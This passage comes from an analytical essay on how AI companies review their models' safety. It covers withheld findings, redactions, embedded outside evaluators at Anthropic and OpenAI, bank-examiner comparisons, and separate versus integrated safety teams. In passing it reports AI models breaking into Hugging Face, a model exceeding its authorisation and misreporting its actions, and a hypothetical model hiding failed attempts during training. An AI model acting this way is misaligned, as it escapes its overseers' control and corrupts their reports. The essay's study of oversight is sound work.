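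The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. In December 2025 Wired reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left after telling colleagues that the company's economic research team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocacy. People close to the team said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. A senior executive told staff that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. This is a reasonable aim for a company, but it could also justify holding back findings about any problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

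Daniel Kokotajlo had made a similar complaint earlier. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that research on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect" and that communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI said that it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate about AI risks was crucial. Kokotajlo did not name a blocked paper. Outsiders can read the paper in the World Bank case and judge whether it was ready, but these accounts describe a general mood, which a company cannot easily prove or disprove.

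### Good reasons for secrecy

Some parts of a report are worth keeping secret. A report on an AI model's safeguards might include the exact instructions that defeat them, which would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model. An inquiry into child abuse has to protect the children. A developer may also have a fair claim to keep its training methods from competitors, especially if publishing them would help less careful companies catch up.

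These reasons usually justify withholding the details but not the finding itself. The team of twelve can report that the safeguards failed in 8% of tests without printing the instructions that got past them. Investigators can state how many cases of abuse a company knew about without identifying anyone. Trade secrets are harder to separate from the finding, because the best evidence that a model is dangerous is sometimes also the best description of how to build it. In those cases, the public version may have to give only the conclusion, and somebody trustworthy has to read the rest.

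Readers can test a redaction by asking whether the company would have removed the same passage if the result had been good. A company that publishes a 1% failure rate for one model can hardly claim that publishing an 8% rate for the next would be a security risk. The test applies to redactions in a company's own reports and in those of outside evaluators such as METR.

In the documents that California's SB 53 requires them to publish, large developers may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. This lets readers know that something is missing and preserves the evidence for a later investigator. The developer still makes the first decision about what to redact, so a company that wanted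 more trust could have someone outside the product unit approve each redaction and show the board the full version.

Of the excuses for withholding a study, poor quality is the hardest to judge, because bad research does need more work. The World Bank and Meta both used it, and it may well have had some merit in Meta's case. A deadline would help. If reviewers and critics still disagree after, say, two months, the organisation could publish the study with the objections attached. Readers could then weigh the study against the objections, which is better than only hearing rumours about it.

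### The cases nobody hears about

Every case here is one where secrecy failed, because successful suppression leaves no public case to describe. Johannesen had a website, someone leaked the Bridge documents, and lawyers forced Meta to hand over its files.

The true number of suppressed findings is very hard to estimate because the known cases don't show what share outsiders discover. Five known cases would imply about ten in total if outsiders discover half, but about a hundred if they discover one in twenty.

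The known cases probably also differ from the hidden ones. They involve large institutions that journalists watch closely, and findings dramatic enough that someone would risk a career to expose them. A dull but important finding, such as a monitoring system that misses slightly more each month, is less likely to produce a whistleblower. But journalists rarely cover a company that publishes an unfavourable report on time, so a reader who knew only these cases would overestimate how often organisations bury findings.

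The auditors' surveys avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on leaks, but they count people under pressure rather than findings. An AI company could do better by having its reviewers log every serious finding on the day they made it. If someone working for the board checked a year later which findings had reached the directors and the public, the company could measure what share got through each of the five steps.

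## Outside reviewers working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an employee of an outside organisation who works inside an AI developer with access to its internal systems. Suppose three of them worked beside the team of twelve. They could see from the same test results that the safeguards fail in 8% of tests, and the executive who decides the team's promotions would have no say in theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI both began such arrangements in autumn 2026.

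### What an outside employer changes

The twelve depend on the product unit or its executive for information, money, careers and permission to publish. An outside employer helps most with money and careers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for both companies, runs on donations and accepts no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. AI companies do give it free use of their models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it has little need for consulting fees and can keep paying an employee who writes a harsh report about Anthropic.

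But METR does need access, and the company can withdraw it. A harsh report might not hurt the employee but could lose METR its next invitation, which matters a lot to an organisation that exists to study models most people can't see. The pressure could then reach the employee through a manager at METR instead of one at Anthropic. Reuters reports that experts also worry because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, as the polluting factories in Gujarat chose their auditors.

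Anthropic's conduct so far is some evidence against this worry. In May 2026 METR published a review that found one of the company's risk arguments inadequate, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. Dropping a well-known critic would also make the company look bad. A less famous evaluator with one large client would have more reason to be careful about criticizing that client.

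Employing reviewers outside the company does much less to help them get information. The product unit's engineers still hold the training logs, and an outsider knows less than the twelve internal reviewers about which logs exist. Permission to publish becomes a contract term, which the company and the evaluator negotiate before anyone knows what the evaluator will find.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how the models had behaved. They first had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was far too much material to read in at most 18 working days between them, so they handed much of the analysis to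 AI agents, which they admitted had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

The investigators deserve credit for admitting this, and a quick account of a serious incident was worth having. But an outside employer can do little about a shortage of time, as the visit shows. A company that wanted a mild report could get one by keeping the visit short, without censoring anyone. There is no evidence that OpenAI intended this, and it extended the visit twice, but the investigators depended on OpenAI for each extra day.

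### Comparing the contracts

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company on 12 September to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Reuters reported in October that in negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

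Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR's team had started work. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, which is the highest of three access tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

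OpenAI had run a smaller pilot in the summer, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing its system for monitoring AI agents inside the company. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
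- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
- Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

The table compares the main terms. A dash marks a term that is unclear.

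| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewers | Systems seen | Staff who may be questioned | Duration | Right to publish | Right to disclose redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier | Anthropic | What Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | – | One investigation | With Anthropic's approval | With Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | Anthropic | More than in the first tier | – | – | Yes, subject to redactions | Yes, and to dispute them |
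| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Anthropic | Roughly what its own risk assessors see | Staff generally, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Ongoing | Yes, subject to redactions | Yes, and to dispute them |
| OpenAI, summer pilot (METR and Redwood Research) | OpenAI | Monitoring of internal AI agents | – | Three weeks | METR published a report in October | – |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Pre-approved staff, and others if OpenAI is told | Four months | Two reports, subject to redactions | Yes |
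| OpenAI, METR | OpenAI | Models and records from one training run | – | – | Yes, subject to redactions | – |
| OpenAI, Transluce | OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents | Pre-approved researchers | Six weeks | Yes, except results about internal-only models | – |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals and training runs | – | – | Yes, as the work progresses | – |

METR has broad access at Anthropic, but at OpenAI it must stay within a single training run, where it can set its own priorities. Because the evaluator is the same, the difference can't be due to its skill or reputation. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this work is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a wider study of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

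The second column varies least. Each company chooses the organisations that review it, and according to Mother Jones, in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the research teams. The team of twelve is in a similar position, since they too work for someone who decides which of them gets the job.

### What OpenAI promised and what it offered

Many AI safety researchers think that OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx compared their position to that of an employee who has no Slack and may discuss work only with approved colleagues (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR report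 carried by Boise State Public Radio, 2026). The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also called the terms a retreat.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

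The critics seem right about the promise, because a reviewer who can't speak freely to colleagues isn't much like an employee. OpenAI's reply is a fair defence of starting small, but the lack of standards was just as obvious in September, when Altman made the promise. The agreements may still produce good work. Apollo will have six people working for four months on a fairly well-defined question, which compares favourably with three people for six days.

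The rules on conversations with employees are perhaps the most important. According to Apollo's summary of its terms, reproduced by thezvi, Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks in June. Apollo can report the gap if the logs show it. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI, which might confirm the gap or refuse to answer, and Apollo will mention any refusal in its report. This protects OpenAI from the real risk of gossip appearing in a public report, while giving it a reason to answer.

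When an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is a weak point, because an engineer who fears a manager's reaction will probably never have that conversation. The IMF's evaluators, by contrast, can arrange interviews without telling anyone's manager. In October, METR asked AI developers to allow private interviews with staff.

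thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments examines whether the company follows its own safety rules. Amodei had listed that task first among the purposes of embedded evaluators. If the product unit pressured OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to approve a model, Apollo or Goodfire could be doing excellent technical work inside the company and never learn about it. Transluce and OpenAI hope to carry out a second assessment in early 2027 that would come closer to examining compliance, because it will cover how test results inform release decisions.

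Some of the assessors also have other ties to OpenAI. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, so its work looks more like consulting than inspection. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire said no. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI, including tests of training methods meant to stop models from scheming, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That experience should help Apollo know where to look, but Apollo may also have to assess methods it helped OpenAI study. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

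### The limits of Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic's terms for METR are better, but METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval.

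The security concern is reasonable. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, one of which involved a stolen key to publicly available models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. To reduce the risk, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work, so the team's six members can't easily ask colleagues for a second opinion. The exception for legal privilege could matter more. A company could put a lot of evidence out of reviewers' reach by sending every awkward incident to its lawyers, and the dispute over the Bridge report shows how hard it is to get such material back.

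Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that reviewers with employee-level access will also face as many documents as employees do, and that a team this size will spend most of its capacity keeping up. Krell sells security services and may be inclined to recommend more of them, but the Hugging Face investigators had the same problem.

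Anthropic's plans for its other evaluators raise a more obvious problem. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work, which will be led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

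Anthropic acknowledges that money from a government or a pooled fund would be better, and that neither source exists yet. Someone has to pay in the meantime, but Anthropic could have its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose the firm and approve the fee, as a bank's board may do when it hires outsiders to review loans. The people whose models Accenture tests would then have less influence over whether the firm gets more work.

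### How METR reviews the redactions

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports for a year before its team began working inside the company, so there is some record of how the terms work. The most useful term is what Apollo calls "meta-transparency", the right to tell the public about the limits of a review. METR can disclose whether Anthropic removed anything from METR's text and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed text.

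For its first review, in October 2025, METR received both the full and the redacted drafts of a report on whether Anthropic's models might commit sabotage, so it could judge whether the redactions would mislead a reader. It also asked for further evidence, which led to several revisions of both Anthropic's report and METR's review. The public probably got a better report this way, but a reviewer who helps to improve a report is less independent of the final version.

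METR handled this well in its next dispute. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that the public could not see, read a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes, and METR wrote a second review that took them into account. In May, METR (2026) published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed.

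METR published both verdicts. If it had published only the second, readers would have seen that it was satisfied but not that it had first reached a different verdict. An internal safety team could likewise keep its original assessment alongside the one that the product unit persuaded it to adopt.

The August 2026 report was a harder case, because the public and private versions gave different impressions. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

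Both versions could be accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but most people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would not guess 1.97. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. No outsider could have made this criticism from the public version alone.

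### The assessment with most of its evidence missing

On the same day, 5 November 2026, METR published a larger study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study was separate from the embedded arrangement and began before it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

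METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. When METR included models from all developers in one of its calculations, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. It thought this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

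METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can do little to determine which explanation is right. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

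Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the risks that worried METR.

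The argument is good for some of the evidence. It would apply equally if METR's conclusion had been flattering, which is one test of an honest redaction. Anthropic also let METR report that its August statement had been too mild, even though Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. But the reason is suspiciously convenient here, because if a company may remove whatever could speed up its rivals, any study of what speeds up AI research will lose most of its evidence.

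Readers have to rely on METR's account. It has some value because METR saw the evidence and had no salary at stake, and because a visible gap is less misleading than a hidden one, as the disclosure models imply. But it is much weaker than evidence that other researchers can examine. METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might have read it differently.

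Redactions are not always this damaging. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of the AI agents the companies used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

The new arrangement may also help, because Anthropic can redact only material in narrow, pre-agreed categories from the embedded team's reports, whereas it could redact any non-public information from the November study. How much this helps will depend largely on how narrow the categories are. Anthropic names training and computing power as examples of commercially sensitive information, and both would be relevant to another study of acceleration.

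A simple improvement would be to let a second outside team, bound to the same secrecy, read the full evidence and publish a short statement on whether it agrees with the first. Competitors would learn nothing new, and the public would no longer have to rely on one team's judgment.

### Are they like bank examiners?

Amodei presented banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators. A large bank knows its own risks better than anyone outside it, so regulators station examiners in its offices to catch dangerous risk-taking early. Anthropic concedes that the parallel isn't perfect.

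Bank examiners differ from METR most in their legal power. In the United States, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, may inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. The bank can't make them leave, and the OCC can order it to stop any unsafe practices they find. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and this seems correct.

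METR compares well on financial independence because it takes no fees from Anthropic. The OCC gets most of its income from fees it charges the banks it supervises. A bank can't stop paying because it dislikes a finding, but it can sometimes change regulators by changing its legal charter, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007 when it left the OCC for an agency with a gentler reputation. Accenture is in a weaker position than METR or the OCC because its client both chose it and pays it.

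Banking regulators also try to stop examiners from growing too close to the banks they supervise. Lead examiners at large banks normally move on after about five years, and federal law bars senior examiners from working for a bank for a year after they leave the agency that supervised it. METR's team has been at Anthropic for only a few weeks, so length of stay is not yet a concern, but AI safety is a small field where people often know each other. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff, and argues that a financial auditor with comparable ties would have to withdraw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's independence from Anthropic.

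It is much less clear that such ties have softened METR's reports, given what METR wrote about the February and August risk reports. Barring evaluators from reviewing the work of a close friend or partner, and making them wait a year before taking a job at the company, would still be easy precautions.

Bank examiners sometimes go easy on banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares the ratings of American banks that federal and state examiners took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Since both groups saw the same banks, differences in their ratings had to come largely from the examiners. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The study linked the state examiners' leniency to higher failure rates, but found no support for the idea that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. Concern for the local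 economy and a shortage of resources explained more of the leniency.

This is good evidence that official examiners can be lenient, but it doesn't show that they become more lenient the longer they stay. The evidence for that is mostly anecdotal. In a 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the finance professor David Beim described examiners who had grown too deferential to the banks where they worked, and one of his interviewees had seen it happen within three weeks. At Wells Fargo, resident OCC examiners knew by early 2010 of some 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices. Staff there later turned out to have opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and the OCC's own review in 2017 found no record that the examiners had looked into the underlying cause of the complaints.

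Even an examiner who works on site and has legal authority may not act on a warning. Having several examiners, some of them new, probably helps.

Bank examination reports, by contrast, are confidential, and a bank may not publish its own rating. Examiners can manage without publicity because their agency can give orders. METR can't, so publication is nearly the only way it can put pressure on Anthropic, and a redaction weakens METR more than it would weaken a bank examiner. The public would be poorly served if Anthropic adopted much of the secrecy of bank examinations along with the practice of having outside reviewers work inside the company.

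### When the law requires an auditor

Outside review at Anthropic and OpenAI is becoming less voluntary. Under the White House Accord, both have agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has said its November agreements support this commitment. The agreements may well satisfy the Accord, but a study of one training run and a six-week review of alignment tests are much narrower than an audit of whether the company's controls work.

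An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A developer that disliked one year's audit would still need another the next year, whereas it can let an embedded evaluator's agreement lapse. But if developers can choose a different auditor each time, auditors will still have a reason to be lenient. A regulator could remove much of that reason by assigning the auditors and paying them from a fund to which all developers contribute.

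The auditors will also need standards to audit against. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and OpenAI hopes its agreements will help establish some. The companies under review are therefore helping to write the first rules for their own review. If pre-approved interviews and six-week visits become normal in 2027, an auditor who asks for the chat logs in 2028 may struggle to explain why the usual terms are not enough.

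## Separate the reviewers or integrate them

An AI company that lets in outside reviewers still has to decide where to put its own. They could answer to the board and have their own budget and tools. Or they could sit among the engineers who train the next model, go to their meetings and answer to the head of research. People who favour separation mostly fear that integrated reviewers will find a problem and keep quiet, while people who favour integration mostly fear that separate reviewers will never hear of it.

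### The argument for separation

The argument has four premises:

1. Product units gain from favourable reviews.
2. People defer to those who control their careers.
3. Separation ends that control.
4. Separated reviewers still learn enough to judge the work.

If all four are true, separated reviewers will report more bad news than integrated ones and miss little of it.

Product units don't always gain from a favourable review, because they also want to know about flaws that customers would notice within a week. In September 2026 OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. Both faults would annoy a paying customer, so the product unit had its own reasons to want them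 fixed. It has much less reason to want to know about a danger that will probably never materialise, or that would mostly hurt people who aren't customers. The premise that product units gain from a favourable review is therefore most accurate for rare and severe risks, which are the main reason for having a safety review.

The evidence that people defer is fairly good. Auditors in Gujarat and loan officers in Argentina both reported more bad news when their incentives changed. Many safety researchers at AI companies are probably unusually committed, but they can leave, and the executive may then choose their successors. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four senior people who left OpenAI's safety and ethics work that summer. One was Chloé Bakalar, reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*). Neither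 article shows that any of them left under pressure.

The claim that separation ends the control is too strong. If the twelve reviewers move to a new safety department whose head answers to the chief executive, their careers still depend on the person who promised customers a release date. Moving them under the board helps more, but directors who are preparing to sell shares to the public also want a successful launch. Reviewers may also still hope for a job in the product unit. Separation probably does give control to someone who gains less from a favourable review, and that weaker premise is enough for the argument.

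The fourth premise is the most doubtful. A separated team can run standard tests on a finished model, but it may struggle to find out what happened in training. The IMF's evaluators, who are about as separate as internal reviewers can be, have described how this distance makes their work harder.

### Friction by design

A former director of the IMF's evaluation office co-wrote an account of the problem that calls it "friction by design". Staff can't control the timing or message of a report on their own work, so some tension is inevitable. Christine Lagarde, then head of the IMF, told a conference in 2011 that the office was "an entity that not many organizations would tolerate". She meant this partly as praise for the office's honesty.

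The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concludes that the rules protecting its independence have made staff less likely to see it as a source of learning. Relations with most staff were broadly positive, but some senior people were defensive and antagonistic. When they disliked a finding, they might try to weaken it by questioning the method or evidence. Staff could dismiss evaluators from outside the IMF as not knowing how it worked, and evaluators from inside sometimes felt cut off from their old colleagues.

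In the survey for the 2013 outside review, 49% of IMF staff called the office ineffective at promoting a learning culture, and only 17% thought it had helped to change the IMF's culture. Staff rated it somewhat better at supporting governance and oversight, with 40% calling it effective. Junior staff described their departments' relationship with the office as collaborative, but respondents saw less collaboration the more senior they were.

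These figures could mean that independence causes friction, but they could also reflect how little staff know about the office. In the same survey, 21% of staff had no familiarity with the office and another 24% were only minimally aware of its work. Even its most widely read report, on the IMF's performance before the financial crisis, had reached only 28% of them. Staff are unlikely to resent an office they barely know, so some of its trouble with learning may come from obscurity, which it could reduce without giving up any independence.

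There is also no integrated IMF evaluation office to compare it with. The nearest comparison is the World Bank's self-evaluations, which were often not very instructive either, even though their writers were close to the work.

In *Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability*, García-Silva, Sembene and Jin (2024) reviewed the office again. About 83% of the country officials who answered their survey said the office had improved the IMF's learning culture, but fewer than half of outside stakeholders agreed. Response rates across the panel's surveys were only around 10% to 15%, so respondents may not be typical. The panel argued that the office's main job is to support the Board's oversight, because nobody else can do that regularly, whereas learning depends just as much on staff and management.

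On that view, some friction is acceptable. The same distinction applies to the team of twelve. If the board wants to know whether a model is safe to release, it can tolerate some resentment among the engineers, but resentment defeats the purpose if the company mainly wants the team to help those engineers build a safer model. Resentment also does more harm to a team with three weeks than to evaluators with 18 months, since an engineer who feels accused may answer slowly.

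### The argument for integration

Supporters of integration argue that reviewers learn more about a model when they work alongside the people building it, because the decisive facts often come up early and informally among colleagues. They also argue that early advice changes more than a late verdict. They accept that integrated reviewers lose some independence, but think other people can make up for that loss.

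Suppose an engineer notices in March that a model scores better in training when it hides its failed attempts, mentions this over lunch, and never writes it down. A reviewer at the table can follow it up that afternoon, while a reviewer in a separate building may not encounter the problem until October, as an odd result in a finished model. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, make a similar case for closeness in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the people closest to the risks must be able to work in "high-trust, high-bandwidth ways" with each other and with outsiders. Korbak had been trying to find out why the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor, which would be very difficult for someone who saw only the finished product.

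Reviewers can learn some decisive things without being integrated into the product unit. For example, an outsider with enough computing time can test whether a finished model helps people break into computer systems. Integration matters more for learning how a model came to behave as it does, or whether it behaves differently when it isn't being tested.

Colleagues may also stop confiding in a reviewer who can delay their launch, so an integrated reviewer with real power might eat lunch with the team and still hear very little. A reviewer without power will hear more, but may treat some of it as confidential and leave it out of the report. People probably still tell a familiar colleague more than they would tell an inspector, so the premise holds, but less strongly.

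The most convincing argument for integrating reviewers is that they can give advice early. Engineers might need a week to change how they reward the model in March. In October, the same change might mean weeks of retraining and a missed launch, and the product unit will fight it. The drawback is that the unit can ignore early advice without having to record why. Reviewers who suggested a safeguard in March may also be slow to notice in October that it doesn't work.

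Reviewers can start early and still be separate, though. García-Silva and colleagues recommended early-stage evaluations so that the IMF could correct course in time, and cited the IMF evaluation office's study of the emergency response to Covid as a good model. They described the rule against interfering with current operations as both a safeguard and a barrier, and noted that most other international lenders have no such rule. A separate safety team could likewise start early if the company allowed it.

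The last premise is only partly true, because a board committee, outside evaluators or a regulator can supply only some of the independence that integrated reviewers give up. If the reviewers soften a finding, the directors receive the softened version. Outside evaluators can test models themselves, and OpenAI has promised its four assessors some of the same internal resources that its researchers use, including source code and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro. But those assessments cover only selected questions, so outsiders have so far replaced only part of the independence that OpenAI may have lost through integration.

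### When each arrangement works better

For a review to get a flaw fixed, the reviewers must learn of it, they must report it, and the product unit must act on the report. If k, r and a are the chances of each step, given the one before, the chance of a fix is

k × r × a

Separation should raise r, while integration should raise k. Integration should also raise a, because the advice comes earlier. Nobody has measured these chances at an AI company, so the numbers in the table are invented.

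| Type of flaw | Separate team | Integrated team |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to fix | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 18% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 45% |
| Would delay the launch | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 18% | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7 ≈ 11% |

The integrated team does far better on flaws that are easy to fix, since nobody minds hearing about them. Its members have much more to lose by reporting a flaw that would delay the launch, so the separate team does better on those. With these numbers, the separate team does better once the integrated reviewers' chance of reporting a flaw falls below about 32%.

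A company could also have both kinds of team. If the two worked independently, the chance that at least one of them got a flaw fixed would be about 55% for the flaw that is cheap to fix and 27% for the expensive one. But they might rely on the same logs and miss the same things, which would make the gain smaller.

### OpenAI's reorganisation

In July 2026 OpenAI moved towards integration. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, and its safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, previously a vice president of research and head of alignment and now vice president of research and safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He also said that safety needed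 "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

Chen's second reason, the argument from early advice, is a good one. The faster pace is less clearly a reason for integration. Two teams with one boss can settle a disagreement quickly, but the boss may favour the team that wants to move faster. Glaese's background in alignment makes this less likely than it would be under an executive who had only shipped products. But the safety teams still have little organisational independence, because they now answer to someone who is also responsible for research.

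Critics quoted in TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* argue that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product. According to the article, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead, so the earlier arrangement may not have been very separate either. OpenAI also lost its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. Such frequent changes are bad for both arrangements, because engineers need time to trust an integrated reviewer and a separate team needs time to build its own tools and authority.

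The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, but on 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times had reported that senior people in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, which OpenAI doesn't dispute. The two sides may therefore disagree mainly about whether people spread across several teams still count as one team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the Preparedness team for about five months, stayed at OpenAI to work on self-improving AI.

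OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the changes would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", Calcalist reports. A specialist who works beside the engineers may understand a cybersecurity risk better than a central team would. The danger is that nobody combines the specialists' findings. One might see that a model is good at finding security holes and another that it sometimes hides what it is doing, without either realising that the same model does both. Jain could combine their findings if they reach Jain in time and in full.

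Events since then count somewhat against the gloomiest predictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day as the denial, disclosed early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI slowed the model's development, and in September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It probably would not have taken either step if its safety staff had lost all influence.

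But OpenAI has not said who made the August decision, so its executives may have influenced it more than its reviewers did. Both decisions also came soon after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, when the company was under close scrutiny and a second disaster would have been very damaging. A better test would be a quiet year in which only the safety team can see a danger in a model that customers love.

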